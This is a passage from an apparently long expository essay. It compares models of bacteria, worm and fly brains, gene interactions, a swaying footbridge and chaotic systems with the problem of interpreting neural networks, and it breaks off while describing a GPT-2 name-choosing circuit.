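The model may still be much more useful than that rule, depending on where its errors are. Suppose 73 of 100 genes are essential and a model classifies 79 correctly. If it got 60 of the essential genes and 19 of the 27 dispensable ones right, it would be a substantial improvement, because the rule never identifies a dispensable gene. If it got all 73 essential genes right but only 6 of the dispensable ones, it would add very little.

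The model omits 124 genes, nearly a quarter of the genome, because nobody knows what they do. Rees-Garbutt and colleagues assume that all are essential in the living bacterium, since some may have fundamental functions. Yet the simulated cell divides without them. If the real cell needs some of these genes, the model must either leave out the problems they solve or handle those problems another way, so the simulated cell's ability to divide doesn't show that the list of parts is complete.

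Its errors were useful. Georgouli and colleagues describe how Sanghvi and colleagues measured the growth of real bacteria after the loss of single genes and looked for the causes when the model disagreed. Some genes had the wrong function in the databases, or a second function that nobody had included. In other cases, the bacterium had an alternative pathway that made up for the missing gene. The team also calculated how fast several enzymes would have to act for the model to match the measured growth, then measured those enzymes. The new measurements supported the calculated values and differed from the published ones by a factor of up to 10,000. This is stronger evidence for that part of the model than the 79%, because the team used growth data to make a specific prediction about enzyme speeds and then tested it directly.

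A later model of the bacterium *E. coli* covers 1,214 genes and has more than 19,000 parameters, all based on measurements. Combining the measurements in one model exposed conflicts that hadn't been apparent when each was considered separately. For example, the published speeds of ribosomes, which build proteins, and of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA were too low for the cell to grow as fast as it does.

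### A minimal cell that grows and divides

Karr's model didn't track in detail where everything was as the cell changed shape. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the cell cycle of JCVI-syn3A in space and time. Researchers made this bacterium, which has fewer than 500 genes, by removing most of the genes it could do without. In the simulation, the membrane grows as lipids and proteins enter it, and the chromosome replicates at a rate that depends on how much raw material the metabolism supplies.

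The model has impressive results, but the measurements behind them had different roles:

| Role of the measurements | Results |
|---|---|
| Constrained or guided the simulation | Growth of the membrane, extent of DNA replication, symmetrical division |
| Matched the simulation | Doubling time, lifetimes of RNA, distribution of proteins, number of ribosomes |
| Not needed to make the prediction | How molecules divide between the daughter cells, and how much the daughters differ |

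Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, a University of Illinois account, that the simulated cell cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one, which lasts about 105 minutes. But the team repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments, so this wasn't a blind test like Sandia's. Yates also writes that the data on DNA replication and symmetrical division both guided and validated the simulations, so those data weren't an independent test.

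The predictions about daughter cells allow a better test. Chance affects which molecules meet and react, so simulated cells differ, and the model predicts a range of outcomes as well as an average. Researchers could count a few kinds of molecule in pairs of real daughter cells and compare the spread with the predicted one. A model that matches the average could easily fail this test.

### What the worm's wiring leaves out

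For brains, the most complete list of parts is usually a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers have had one for the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that it had a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, which later work had to fill. To test how well such a map predicts the signals that travel through it, researchers have to activate each neuron and see which others respond.

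Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how neurons across most of the worm's head respond when one of them is stimulated. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron for less than a second and recorded the others. In 113 worms they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 6% of those pairs passed their strict test for a reliable response.

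They then built a model from the connectome. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, the contact points between neurons. They used gene activity to determine whether a connection excites or inhibits, and common assumptions to set the timing. Because a signal can reach a neuron by many routes, they simulated the whole network and compared the simulated responses with the measured ones.

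Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger real one. But the model predicted the size of the responses poorly. Randi and colleagues measured agreement with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average response for every pair. Their model scored below 0. When they adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to fit the measurements as well as possible, without adding new connections, agreement improved but remained poor.

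One reason is that neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses were weak or absent in mutants that can't release neuropeptides properly. The three types also carry receptors for the neuropeptides that RID makes, which is genetic evidence for the same explanation. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, maps this neuropeptide network.

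The connectome predicted responses better in the mutants than in normal worms, but still poorly, so neuropeptides don't account for the whole mismatch. The model's assumptions about timing may be wrong, and responses varied between worms and between trials in the same worm. The engineered worms were also much less active than normal ones, and the experimenters held them still, so some of the mismatch may come from the experiment rather than the wiring.

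Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons would be active together without stimulation. A model based on the neurons' measured responses to stimulation did better than one based on the connectome. Modellers can now test narrower models against the same measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, simulates stimulating a small set of neurons that control movement and compares the results with the measured map.

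### A fly's brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly's brain is hundreds of times larger than the worm's, yet a very simple model of it has made many correct predictions. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons using the fly's connectome. Each model neuron rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons raise or lower its voltage, which drifts back to rest if they stop. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and passes a signal on. The team took nearly all the numbers from earlier research. The only free parameter was the strength of each synapse, which was the same throughout the brain.

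Without training the model on any task, the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. Activity reached MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 simulations with the connection strengths shuffled. The shuffled wiring is a useful null model, but shuffling disrupts so much that a connectome that was only roughly correct might also have passed.

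In a harder test, the team compared the model with living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 types, or 95%. Since most types have no effect, always predicting "no extension" would have been right for 92, or 87%. The top row is more impressive. Ten of the 11 types that the model predicted would move the proboscis did so, while 11 types picked at random would probably have included only one or two that did.

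Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% if this screen is left out. Some of the predictions were unexpected. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding. It also predicted that, unlike the neurons that detect bitter tastes, they would not stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

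The model also predicted that only one of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would strongly activate a neuron involved in grooming, and recordings from flies matched this prediction. A researcher looking only at the wiring diagram might expect both groups to activate the grooming neuron, because both connect to it directly, the stronger activator through 103 synapses and the weaker one through 78. In the simulation, the weaker group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, and silencing those three lets the group activate it. The team hadn't yet tested this explanation in flies.

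The model's mistakes also had plausible explanations. Every simulated neuron is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In real flies, one neuron may inhibit a second that normally inhibits a third, which could explain why the model missed the effect of a neuron called Phantom. Another missed neuron, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, as RID does in the worm. The model also ignores the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them and the fly's internal state, such as hunger. Shiu and colleagues therefore didn't expect it to predict exact firing rates, and mostly tested whether a neuron would fire or a behaviour would change.

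Sapkal and colleagues have since used the model to identify neurons that regulate walking. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the wiring differently to predict that six types of visual neuron help flies recognise shapes, which experimenters can now test. But the same connectome can suggest different accounts of the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that almost any two neurons are linked by a short path, which could mean that signals spread widely. In its model of neural activity, however, small groups of neurons worked largely independently. It concludes that experimenters will have to disturb neurons to find out how far signals spread.

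### Adding the job to the wiring

Modellers can sometimes infer unknown properties of individual neurons from what the circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial neural network with the wiring of 64 types of neuron from the fly's visual system. It had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 unknown parameters, because all neurons of one type shared the same properties. The team estimated the parameters by training the network to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies.

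They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter, and others to light getting dimmer. Taken together, the ten versions predicted the correct preference for all 32 types where experimenters had established it. They also correctly identified the main neurons that detect movement in a particular direction. The team then removed some of the information to see what each prediction depended on:

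| Information available to the model | Brighter or dimmer? | Sensitive to direction? | Which direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, no training | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Training, with known connections and signs but not synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |

Wiring alone was therefore enough to predict one property of these neurons but not another. When the team trained models given only which types of neuron connect, the predictions were poor. Predicting both properties required both the wiring and the job.

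Even with both, the 50 versions did not all give the same answer. In some, a neuron called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in flies. In others, it responded to downward motion or had no preferred direction. The upward group performed the task best, but its average error was only 0.4% lower than the downward group's. The two groups also predicted different responses from a pair of neurons that inhibit T4c. An experimenter could measure T4c's preferred direction to rule out the wrong group, then use the other group to predict how those two neurons respond.

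The recordings played no part in the training, but the predictions weren't blind, because all these comparisons used already published results. The team also tested the approach on artificial networks whose activity they knew exactly. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, copied only the pattern of connections, and trained the copies on the same task. When each network had 10% of the possible connections, the activity of neurons in the copy and the original had a median correlation of 0.85. With 80%, it fell to 0.38, because a densely connected network can do the same task in more ways. If the copies also started with rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case.

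### What the successes share

Wiring predicted behaviour well in the fly but signals poorly in the worm, partly because the studies asked different questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a response would occur, in circuits that run from known senses to known movements. Randi and colleagues asked how large the response would be across most of the worm's head. The worm's wiring did help when they asked a coarser question, whether pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to respond more. A model can therefore be good enough to find the neurons that trigger feeding but not good enough to calculate how strongly each one fires.

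The more successful models also used measurements of how the parts respond, or a substitute for them. Hodgkin and Huxley measured how the membrane of a living fibre responded at many voltages. In the worm, measured responses predicted spontaneous activity better than the connectome did. Lappalainen and colleagues had no such measurements for most neurons, but training their model on the right task partly made up for this.

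All of these successes depended partly on knowing what the whole system does. The modellers knew in advance that the fibre carries impulses, that the bacterium divides and that the fly's circuits control feeding or detect motion. They used this knowledge to choose what to simulate and which outputs to check, and in the visual system they also used it to set most of the missing parameter values. Someone with only the connectome would not have known which of the fly's 127,400 neurons to switch on.

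Interpretability researchers could copy the design of the squid experiment. They could feed a component a wide range of its usual kinds of inputs, fit a simple rule to its outputs, and replace the component with the rule. If the network still behaves correctly on a task they didn't use for fitting, the rule has captured what the component contributes to that task.

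## When does knowing the parts fail to predict the whole?

Replacing one component with a fitted rule shows whether the rule works while the rest of the system stays the same, but not what happens when two components change at once or when the system runs in new surroundings. Both kinds of change have surprised people who understood the parts well. Some systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows every part exactly.

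### Adding the effects of two genes

The simplest way to predict the effect of changing two genes is to add up the effects of changing each one alone. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, write this additive rule as

y_AB = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_0 is the activity of a third gene in an untreated cell, y_A and y_B are its activity after an experimenter boosts gene A or gene B alone, and y_AB is the prediction for boosting both. The rule subtracts y_0 because y_A and y_B both include it.

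The activities are logarithms, so adding them means multiplying the ordinary quantities. Suppose a cell normally has 32 RNA copies of the third gene, 64 after the experimenter boosts A and 128 after she boosts B. In base-2 logarithms these are 5, 6 and 7, so the rule predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8, or 256 copies. If she applied the same rule to the ordinary counts, she would predict 64 + 128 − 32 = 160. A measurement of 256 would show no interaction on the logarithmic scale but a large one on the ordinary scale, so a claim that two parts interact is incomplete until it specifies the scale. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have long known about this dependence on scale.

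The combined effect of two genes can differ from the sum of their separate effects for ordinary reasons. If genes A and B both raise a third gene's activity, and A alone brings it close to its maximum, B can add little. Geneticists call this buffering. When the combined effect is larger than the sum, they call it synergy.

Norman and colleagues boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues searched the results for departures from the rule. For each pair, they compared the rule's prediction with the measured activity of 1,000 other genes, for a total of 124,000 comparisons. They identified 5,035 interactions, about 4% of the comparisons. Buffering accounted for 2.3% of all comparisons and synergy for 0.6%. In the remaining interactions, A and B had opposite effects on the gene.

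The 96% success rate overstates how well the rule works, because the rule also succeeds whenever a gene hardly responds to A, B or both. Gao (2026), in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, added up departures from the rule of every size in the same data and found that they came to 68% of the pairs' total effect. Some of that is probably measurement noise, but a biologist who relied on addition alone could clearly miss a large part of the effect.

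### Can deep networks predict the interactions?

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested whether seven deep neural networks could predict better than the additive rule. Five were foundation models, already trained on the gene activity of very large numbers of cells. The team gave the networks the results for all 100 single genes and half of the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. Every network had a larger average error than the additive rule, which uses no data on pairs.

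The networks also failed to identify which genes would depart from the additive rule. The team took the cases where a network's prediction differed most from the additive one and checked whether those genes really interacted. No network did better than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline has some predictive value because, when A and B both strongly affect a gene, predicting no change amounts to predicting buffering, the most common kind of interaction. The networks mostly predicted buffering too. They rarely predicted synergy, and it was even rarer for them to predict it correctly.

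For single genes absent from the training data, none of the networks consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average of the training results. The best method was a linear model trained on a different experiment in which researchers disturbed genes. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly. As in the worm, measured responses to intervention were more useful for prediction than descriptions of the undisturbed system.

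### Was the measure to blame?

Miller, Mejia and colleagues argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) that such results come largely from poor measures of error. Suppose, for example, that boosting a gene changes 20 of 1,000 other genes by 1 unit each, and every measurement has a typical error of 0.2.

| Prediction | Total squared error |
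|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 |
| No change | 40 + 20 × 1² = 60 |
| Right about all 20 genes, off by 0.15 on the other 980 | 40 + 980 × 0.15² ≈ 62 |

The last model found every gene that changed, yet it scored worse than a model that found none. Miller and colleagues therefore test each measure on predictions they know to be good or bad, and trust it only if it separates the two well. Across 14 datasets and 13 measures, the commonly used measures often failed this test, while those based on ranks or on weighting the genes passed consistently. On the measures that passed, deep networks beat the average, the linear models and the prediction of no change.

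This is a sensible way to choose a measure, and it weakens the broad claim that the networks had learned nothing useful. It is weaker evidence that they can predict pairs, because even on these measures they beat the additive rule only in some cases. Drug Discovery News' *Shift Bioscience demonstrates improved metric calibration enhances virtual cell model performance* reports that the work comes from a company where Miller leads machine learning, and that the results support using such models to find drug targets.

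In workshop slides titled *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) list a drawback for every measure they consider. For instance, scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out the others, so a model that wrongly predicts changes everywhere is not penalized. Their original study had also used this measure, and the additive rule still performed best.

Larger comparisons have mostly supported them on pairs. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. Simple additive and linear models often beat more complex ones when the training data included one or both of the genes perturbed alone, and the foundation models underestimated synergy. One network, PerturbNet, was much better than the rest at identifying which genes changed significantly. Gao tested eight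 methods on pairs from two datasets. The network CPA beat addition on 29 of 44 pairs in one dataset but in only 11 of 75 tests in the other. For GEARS, a network designed for this task, the predictions that differed most from addition almost always had the largest errors, although this pattern was much weaker when only the 20 most changed genes were counted.

Networks may also be able to learn interactions. *OCCAM* (2026) reports a network that did slightly better than addition on pairs from Norman's experiment, with a larger advantage on the less additive pairs. Zhang (2026), in *Predicting transcriptional interactions with GrnPFN*, trained a network on 140,000 simulated experiments with random gene networks so that it could learn how saturation and shared targets produce interactions. The trained network predicted only the part of the response that addition does not explain. On the leukaemia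 cells, its predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with the measured interactions, compared with 0.47 for GEARS. A much simpler statistical method, fitted to the same measured pairs, scored 0.58, so the new network is mainly an improvement when experimenters have measured few pairs or none.

Zhang also found that measurement error can inflate scores for predicting interactions. The measured interaction is the combined effect minus both single effects, so any error in a single effect also appears in the interaction with its sign reversed. In one dataset, a predictor that assumed a drug would cancel the effect of a lost gene scored 0.90. When Zhang calculated the single effects and the interactions from separate cells, the score fell to about zero. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake by estimating the effects of single and joint ablations from the same small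 sample of prompts.

The additive rule is easy to apply to a neural network. Suppose ablating one component lowers the score for the right answer by 1 point, and ablating another lowers it by 2. If ablating both lowers it by 3, separate accounts of the two components may be enough. If ablating both lowers it by 7, each account leaves out an effect that appears only when the other component is missing.

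### How fast the combinations grow

As the number of parts grows, measuring all their interactions directly soon becomes impossible. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so Norman's 100 genes form 4,950 pairs, of which the experiment covered about 2.5%. The same genes form 161,700 groups of three. If each gene is either boosted or left alone, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰.

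The number of measurements needed to predict how a system of 100 parts behaves depends on how the parts interact. If their effects simply add, 100 measurements, one for each part, predict every combination. If pairs interact but larger groups add nothing new, 5,050 measurements of single parts and pairs are enough. If groups of any size can have additional effects, the experimenter has to measure all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Biologists and interpretability researchers both have to hope that most high-order interactions are small, and they can test this by measuring a random sample of larger groups and comparing the results with predictions from single parts and pairs.

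### A bridge and its walkers

Sometimes the missing interaction is with something outside the system. London's Millennium Bridge, a 325-metre footbridge, opened in June 2000 and swayed alarmingly from side to side under its first crowds. Engineers knew how a deck bends and that people push sideways with every step. But the sideways push is only about a tenth of the vertical one, and they assumed that the pushes of people walking out of step would roughly cancel.

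*Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains why the pushes don't cancel on a moving deck. Two people may put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing the deck left and the other pushing it right with equal force. If the deck then moves left, the first person's leg leans over further and pushes harder to the left, while the second person's leg becomes more upright and pushes less to the right. The net push is now to the left, the direction the deck is already moving, so together they add energy to the sway.

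A bridge's damping is its tendency to make a sway die away. Belykh and colleagues write the total damping as

c = c_0 + Nσ

where c_0 is the damping of the empty bridge, N is the number of walkers and σ is the average contribution of each. Since σ is usually negative, every extra walker reduces the damping. It reaches zero at the critical number

N_crit = −c_0/σ

and beyond that point even a tiny sway will grow.

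According to ScienceAlert's *There's a fascinating new explanation for why crowds cause bridges to start*, the critical number of walkers for the Millennium Bridge is about 165. Each walker cancels about 1/165 of the bridge's damping. With 100 people on the bridge, 39% of the damping remains and the deck feels steady. With 160 people, 3% remains, and with 170 the total damping is negative. Doubling the bridge's damping would raise the critical number to 330. Arup, the firm that re-engineered the bridge, found that walkers reduced the damping on average, and cured the sway by installing dampers.

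On the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal, the deck's measured sideways acceleration rose suddenly as the crowd grew. It peaked at 0.2 metres per second squared with 73 people and 1.2 with 145. The crowd had doubled but the acceleration had increased sixfold, so scaling up the smaller figure would not have predicted the larger one.

Belykh and colleagues argue that a bridge can start to sway without walkers falling into step with it, and that any falling into step is a consequence of the sway. This contradicts the popular explanation of the Millennium Bridge's sway, which is that the walkers fell into step with the bridge and so pushed it in unison. When crowds made Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge sway, it moved at two frequencies at once, and neither matched the average walking frequency. The most definitive study of footsteps they cite, on another bridge, estimated that at most 20%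 of the crowd were in time with the deck. Videos of the Millennium Bridge show people's upper bodies rocking together, but not whether their feet landed together. Four days after the bridge opened, the physicist Brian Josephson suggested that people trying to keep their balance had caused the sway.

There is a strong case that a bridge can start to sway without people walking in step. A simulation in which walkers readily fell into step also became unstable at about the predicted number of walkers. The survey of bridges is weaker evidence than it appears, because the "no evidence" of walking in step it records for many of them may only mean that nobody checked. Walking in step could still make a sway larger once it has begun, or sometimes smaller.

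No test of the empty bridge could have revealed the problem. The sway can still be explained from the parts, because the formula predicts the critical number of walkers from the bridge's damping and the average effect of one walker. The engineers' mistake was to leave the walkers out of the system they analyzed. A researcher who explains a language model's answers to single prompts could make the same mistake. In use, the model's earlier output becomes part of its input, and users adjust their next question to its last answer, so small effects can build up in ways that single prompts never show.

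### Small errors and missing shortcuts

Chaotic systems are hard to predict even when a forecaster correctly understands the parts and their surroundings. Suppose an error in a weather forecast doubles every day. An error of 0.001 °C in today's temperatures grows to about 1 °C in ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten days. The forecaster can still predict that July will be warmer than January, because averages over many possible histories don't depend on today's exact temperatures.

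A developer can copy a neural network's state exactly and repeat a run, so chaos doesn't stop her from finding out what the network will do on a given input. But an explanation that is only approximately right can still fail to predict a long answer. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts 99% of a language model's next fragments of text, and its errors are independent. The chance that it predicts every fragment of a 100-fragment answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 1,000 fragments it is about 0.004%. One wrong fragment may change only the wording, or it may send the rest of the answer in another direction. Researchers should therefore test explanations on whole answers as well as on single fragments.

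Some processes are hard to predict even without any measurement error. In a pattern called Rule 30, which Stephen Wolfram studied in the 1980s, each cell in a row is black or white. In the next row, a cell is black if exactly one of these is true: the cell above and to its left is black, or at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black. This rule fully describes the parts. Yet if the first row has only one black cell, nobody knows a much quicker way to find the colour of the centre cell in the millionth row than working out the rows one by one, though nobody has proved that a quicker way is impossible.

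Other questions about the same pattern are easy to answer without running it. It grows by one cell on each side at every step, so after n steps it is 2n + 1 cells wide. Similarly, there might be no shortcut for predicting a neural network's exact answer to a prompt, but a simple one for a narrower question, such as whether the answer will be in French.

### The cost of finding a circuit

A researcher who can already run a network may still want to find the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. The obvious method is to test every subset of the network's components. With 40 components there are about a trillion subsets, and a computer that tests a million a second would need about 13 days. With 60 components it would need more than 36,000 years.

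A cleverer method might avoid testing them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that for many questions about circuits, no method is efficient on every network, assuming some widely believed conjectures in computer science are true. A method is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube. They studied multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of deep network.

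Interpretability researchers often assume that networks carry out their abilities through small circuits, which might make the search easier. Checking every small circuit would still be impractical, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 components from 1,000. A method would be practical if its running time grew steeply only with the circuit's size, and gently with the network's. Adolfi and colleagues showed that no such method exists for many of the questions either, under the same sort of assumption. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) had earlier concluded that explaining cognition through circuits stays hard even after removing many practical obstacles, and that settling for an approximate answer doesn't help.

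These proofs show that, in the worst case, every efficient method fails on some networks, but those networks may look nothing like the ones that training produces. Finding the shortest delivery route is also intractable in the worst case, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. However, computer scientists have reliable ways to approximate many routing problems, and they lack them for the circuit problems. A circuit can be informative without being the smallest, and Adolfi and colleagues found some less demanding questions that are tractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The proofs still give a reason to distrust any claim that a fast, general method always finds the smallest circuit.

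### Laws that hold whatever the details

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that knowing the laws for the parts doesn't let anyone work upwards from them to everything else. Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, is an example. Experimenters discovered it in 1911. By the late 1920s physicists had the equations that govern electrons, but they didn't have a satisfactory theory of superconductivity until 1957. The equations weren't missing anything, but physicists still had to discover which collective behaviour of the electrons mattered, even though they already knew what they were trying to explain.

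In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), Robert Laughlin and David Pines went further. They pointed out that nobody can solve the equations of ordinary matter accurately for more than a handful of particles, but some large-scale properties hold almost perfectly in any sample, however impure. One is the Josephson effect, an electrical effect so regular that physicists use it to measure fundamental constants. In such cases, a physicist can predict the whole without knowing most of the details, and studying more of them wouldn't improve the prediction.

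Dice are a small example of how details can stop mattering. A fair die has an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. The total of 1,000 rolls has an average of 3,500 and a standard deviation of about 54, and its distribution is very close to a bell curve. Any other die with the same average and standard deviation gives almost the same curve, whatever numbers are on its faces. Physicists call this kind of independence from detail "universality."

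Universality makes prediction easier but explanation harder, because many different dice produce the same totals and nobody can work out the faces of a die from the totals alone. The law also requires that the rolls not influence each other too strongly. If they did, the totals could spread much more widely, so a forecaster has to know at least how strongly the rolls are linked before she can ignore the other details of the dice.

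### In principle or in practice?

A prediction fails in practice when better data, more computing time or a better choice of variables would fix it. It fails in principle when even someone with complete information about the parts and their surroundings, and unlimited time to calculate, could not get it right. Philosophers call a property weakly emergent if it follows from the parts but only through long calculation or simulation, and strongly emergent if it does not follow from them at all.

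None of the cases here requires strong emergence. Experimenters can measure a pair of genes, engineers can include walkers in their model of a bridge, and anyone with enough time can run Rule 30. A neural network's weights, input and any random choices determine its output, so the output isn't strongly emergent either. These failures of prediction are practical, but they can still be large. No foreseeable computer will test 10³⁰ combinations of genes, and in a chaotic system any measurement error, however small, grows until the prediction fails.

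These failures of prediction need different remedies. More data on single parts won't reveal how pairs interact, and knowing how every pair of parts in a bridge interacts won't reveal how a crowd affects it. When no shortcut can predict a process's outcome, a researcher should run the process and study the results. She may not need to study the parts at all if a large-scale law applies.

### Studying networks from the top down

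Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Meteorologists don't trace every molecule, they wrote, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. They argued that AI researchers should also begin with large-scale patterns, because neural networks are complex systems too, with huge numbers of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections.

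Another argument is that a description short enough for a person to understand is unlikely to capture an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights fill terabytes, and a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the behaviour, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A shorter description also leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

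Hendrycks and Hiscott base their last argument on the record of AI interpretability. In one study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. A months-long study of the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla found components involved in one task, but these components explained less when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

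The record is a fair reason to be sceptical of individual findings, but the comparison with meteorology partly undercuts the argument for starting at the top. Weather forecasters calculate from the bottom up. Their computers divide the atmosphere into boxes and use laws of motion and heat to work out how each box affects its neighbours. The forecasters succeed because they chose boxes instead of molecules, which is better evidence for choosing a good level of description than for starting at the top.

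The argument about length is also weaker than it seems. A paragraph can't describe everything a model does, but it might explain how the model does one thing, just as a few sentences can explain how a cash register carries digits when it adds. A single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit, so it must leave out rare cases too. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. That could mean studying single parts reveals little, but redundancy would also explain it.

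In practice the two approaches are more similar than their names suggest. A sparse autoencoder's features are also patterns across many neurons, and a direction found from the top down needs the same checks as any other feature. If strengthening the direction makes a model more honest, the direction can affect honesty, but this doesn't show what determines whether the model lies.

Whether that missing knowledge matters depends on the purpose. Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly want models to behave safely, and a reliable control may be enough for that. They were responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also hopes that interpretability will show people what AI systems have found in DNA and protein data. A control that only strengthens or weakens a trait can't reveal those findings. Williams and colleagues agree that the field should examine its assumptions, but they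 want mechanistic researchers to do so with philosophers' help, not give up.

### A mechanics of learning

A different kind of top-down study looks for regularities in how networks learn, rather than examining what any particular network has learned. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of this kind is already emerging and propose calling it "learning mechanics". They note that researchers know the rule that updates the weights and can record every step of training, so the obstacle is complexity rather than missing information.

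Physicists handle systems with too many particles to track by describing totals and averages, and some researchers expect the same approach to work for neural networks. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly. A network's behaviour also often gets simpler as its layers become infinitely wide, much as a gas is easier to describe when it has a vast number of molecules. Different networks also tend to develop similar internal representations, which is a possible case of universality.

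The best-known regularities are scaling laws, which relate a network's average error to its size or its amount of training data. In a typical form,

E = E_∞ + aN^(−b)

where N is the number of weights, E_∞ is the error that no increase in size can remove, and a and b are numbers fitted to smaller networks. If b is 0.1, making a network ten times larger multiplies the removable error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. A developer can use this to estimate the average error of a network that she hasn't built yet, without knowing anything about its circuits.

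She can't use it to find out whether that network will lie to its users. Two networks could have the same average error but differ on the rare inputs that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. Simon and colleagues accept limits of this kind and say that a useful theory must leave out detail, as a map does. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other.

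The comparison is reasonable, but most of the benefit to interpretability is still to come. If learning mechanics could predict a network's representations from its data and training, an interpretability researcher would know what to look for before she examined the network. She would then have a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, which she doesn't get by searching thousands of features for something recognisable.

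## How do published explanations of language models fare under these tests?

Researchers can make predictions that might fail before they have a theory of learning, because every published explanation of a language model implies some. Two of these explanations show how the tests work in practice. One, from 2022, describes how a small model completes a single kind of sentence. The other, from July 2026, makes a broad claim about how large commercial models reason.

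### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure gives the right answer:

1. List the names so far: Mary, John, John.
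2. Cross out any name that appears twice: John.
3. Output the name that is left: Mary.

Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure. A head gives each earlier word a weight and mostly carries information from the words with the largest weights, which researchers call attending to those words. The main groups of heads work at the second "John" and at the final "to":

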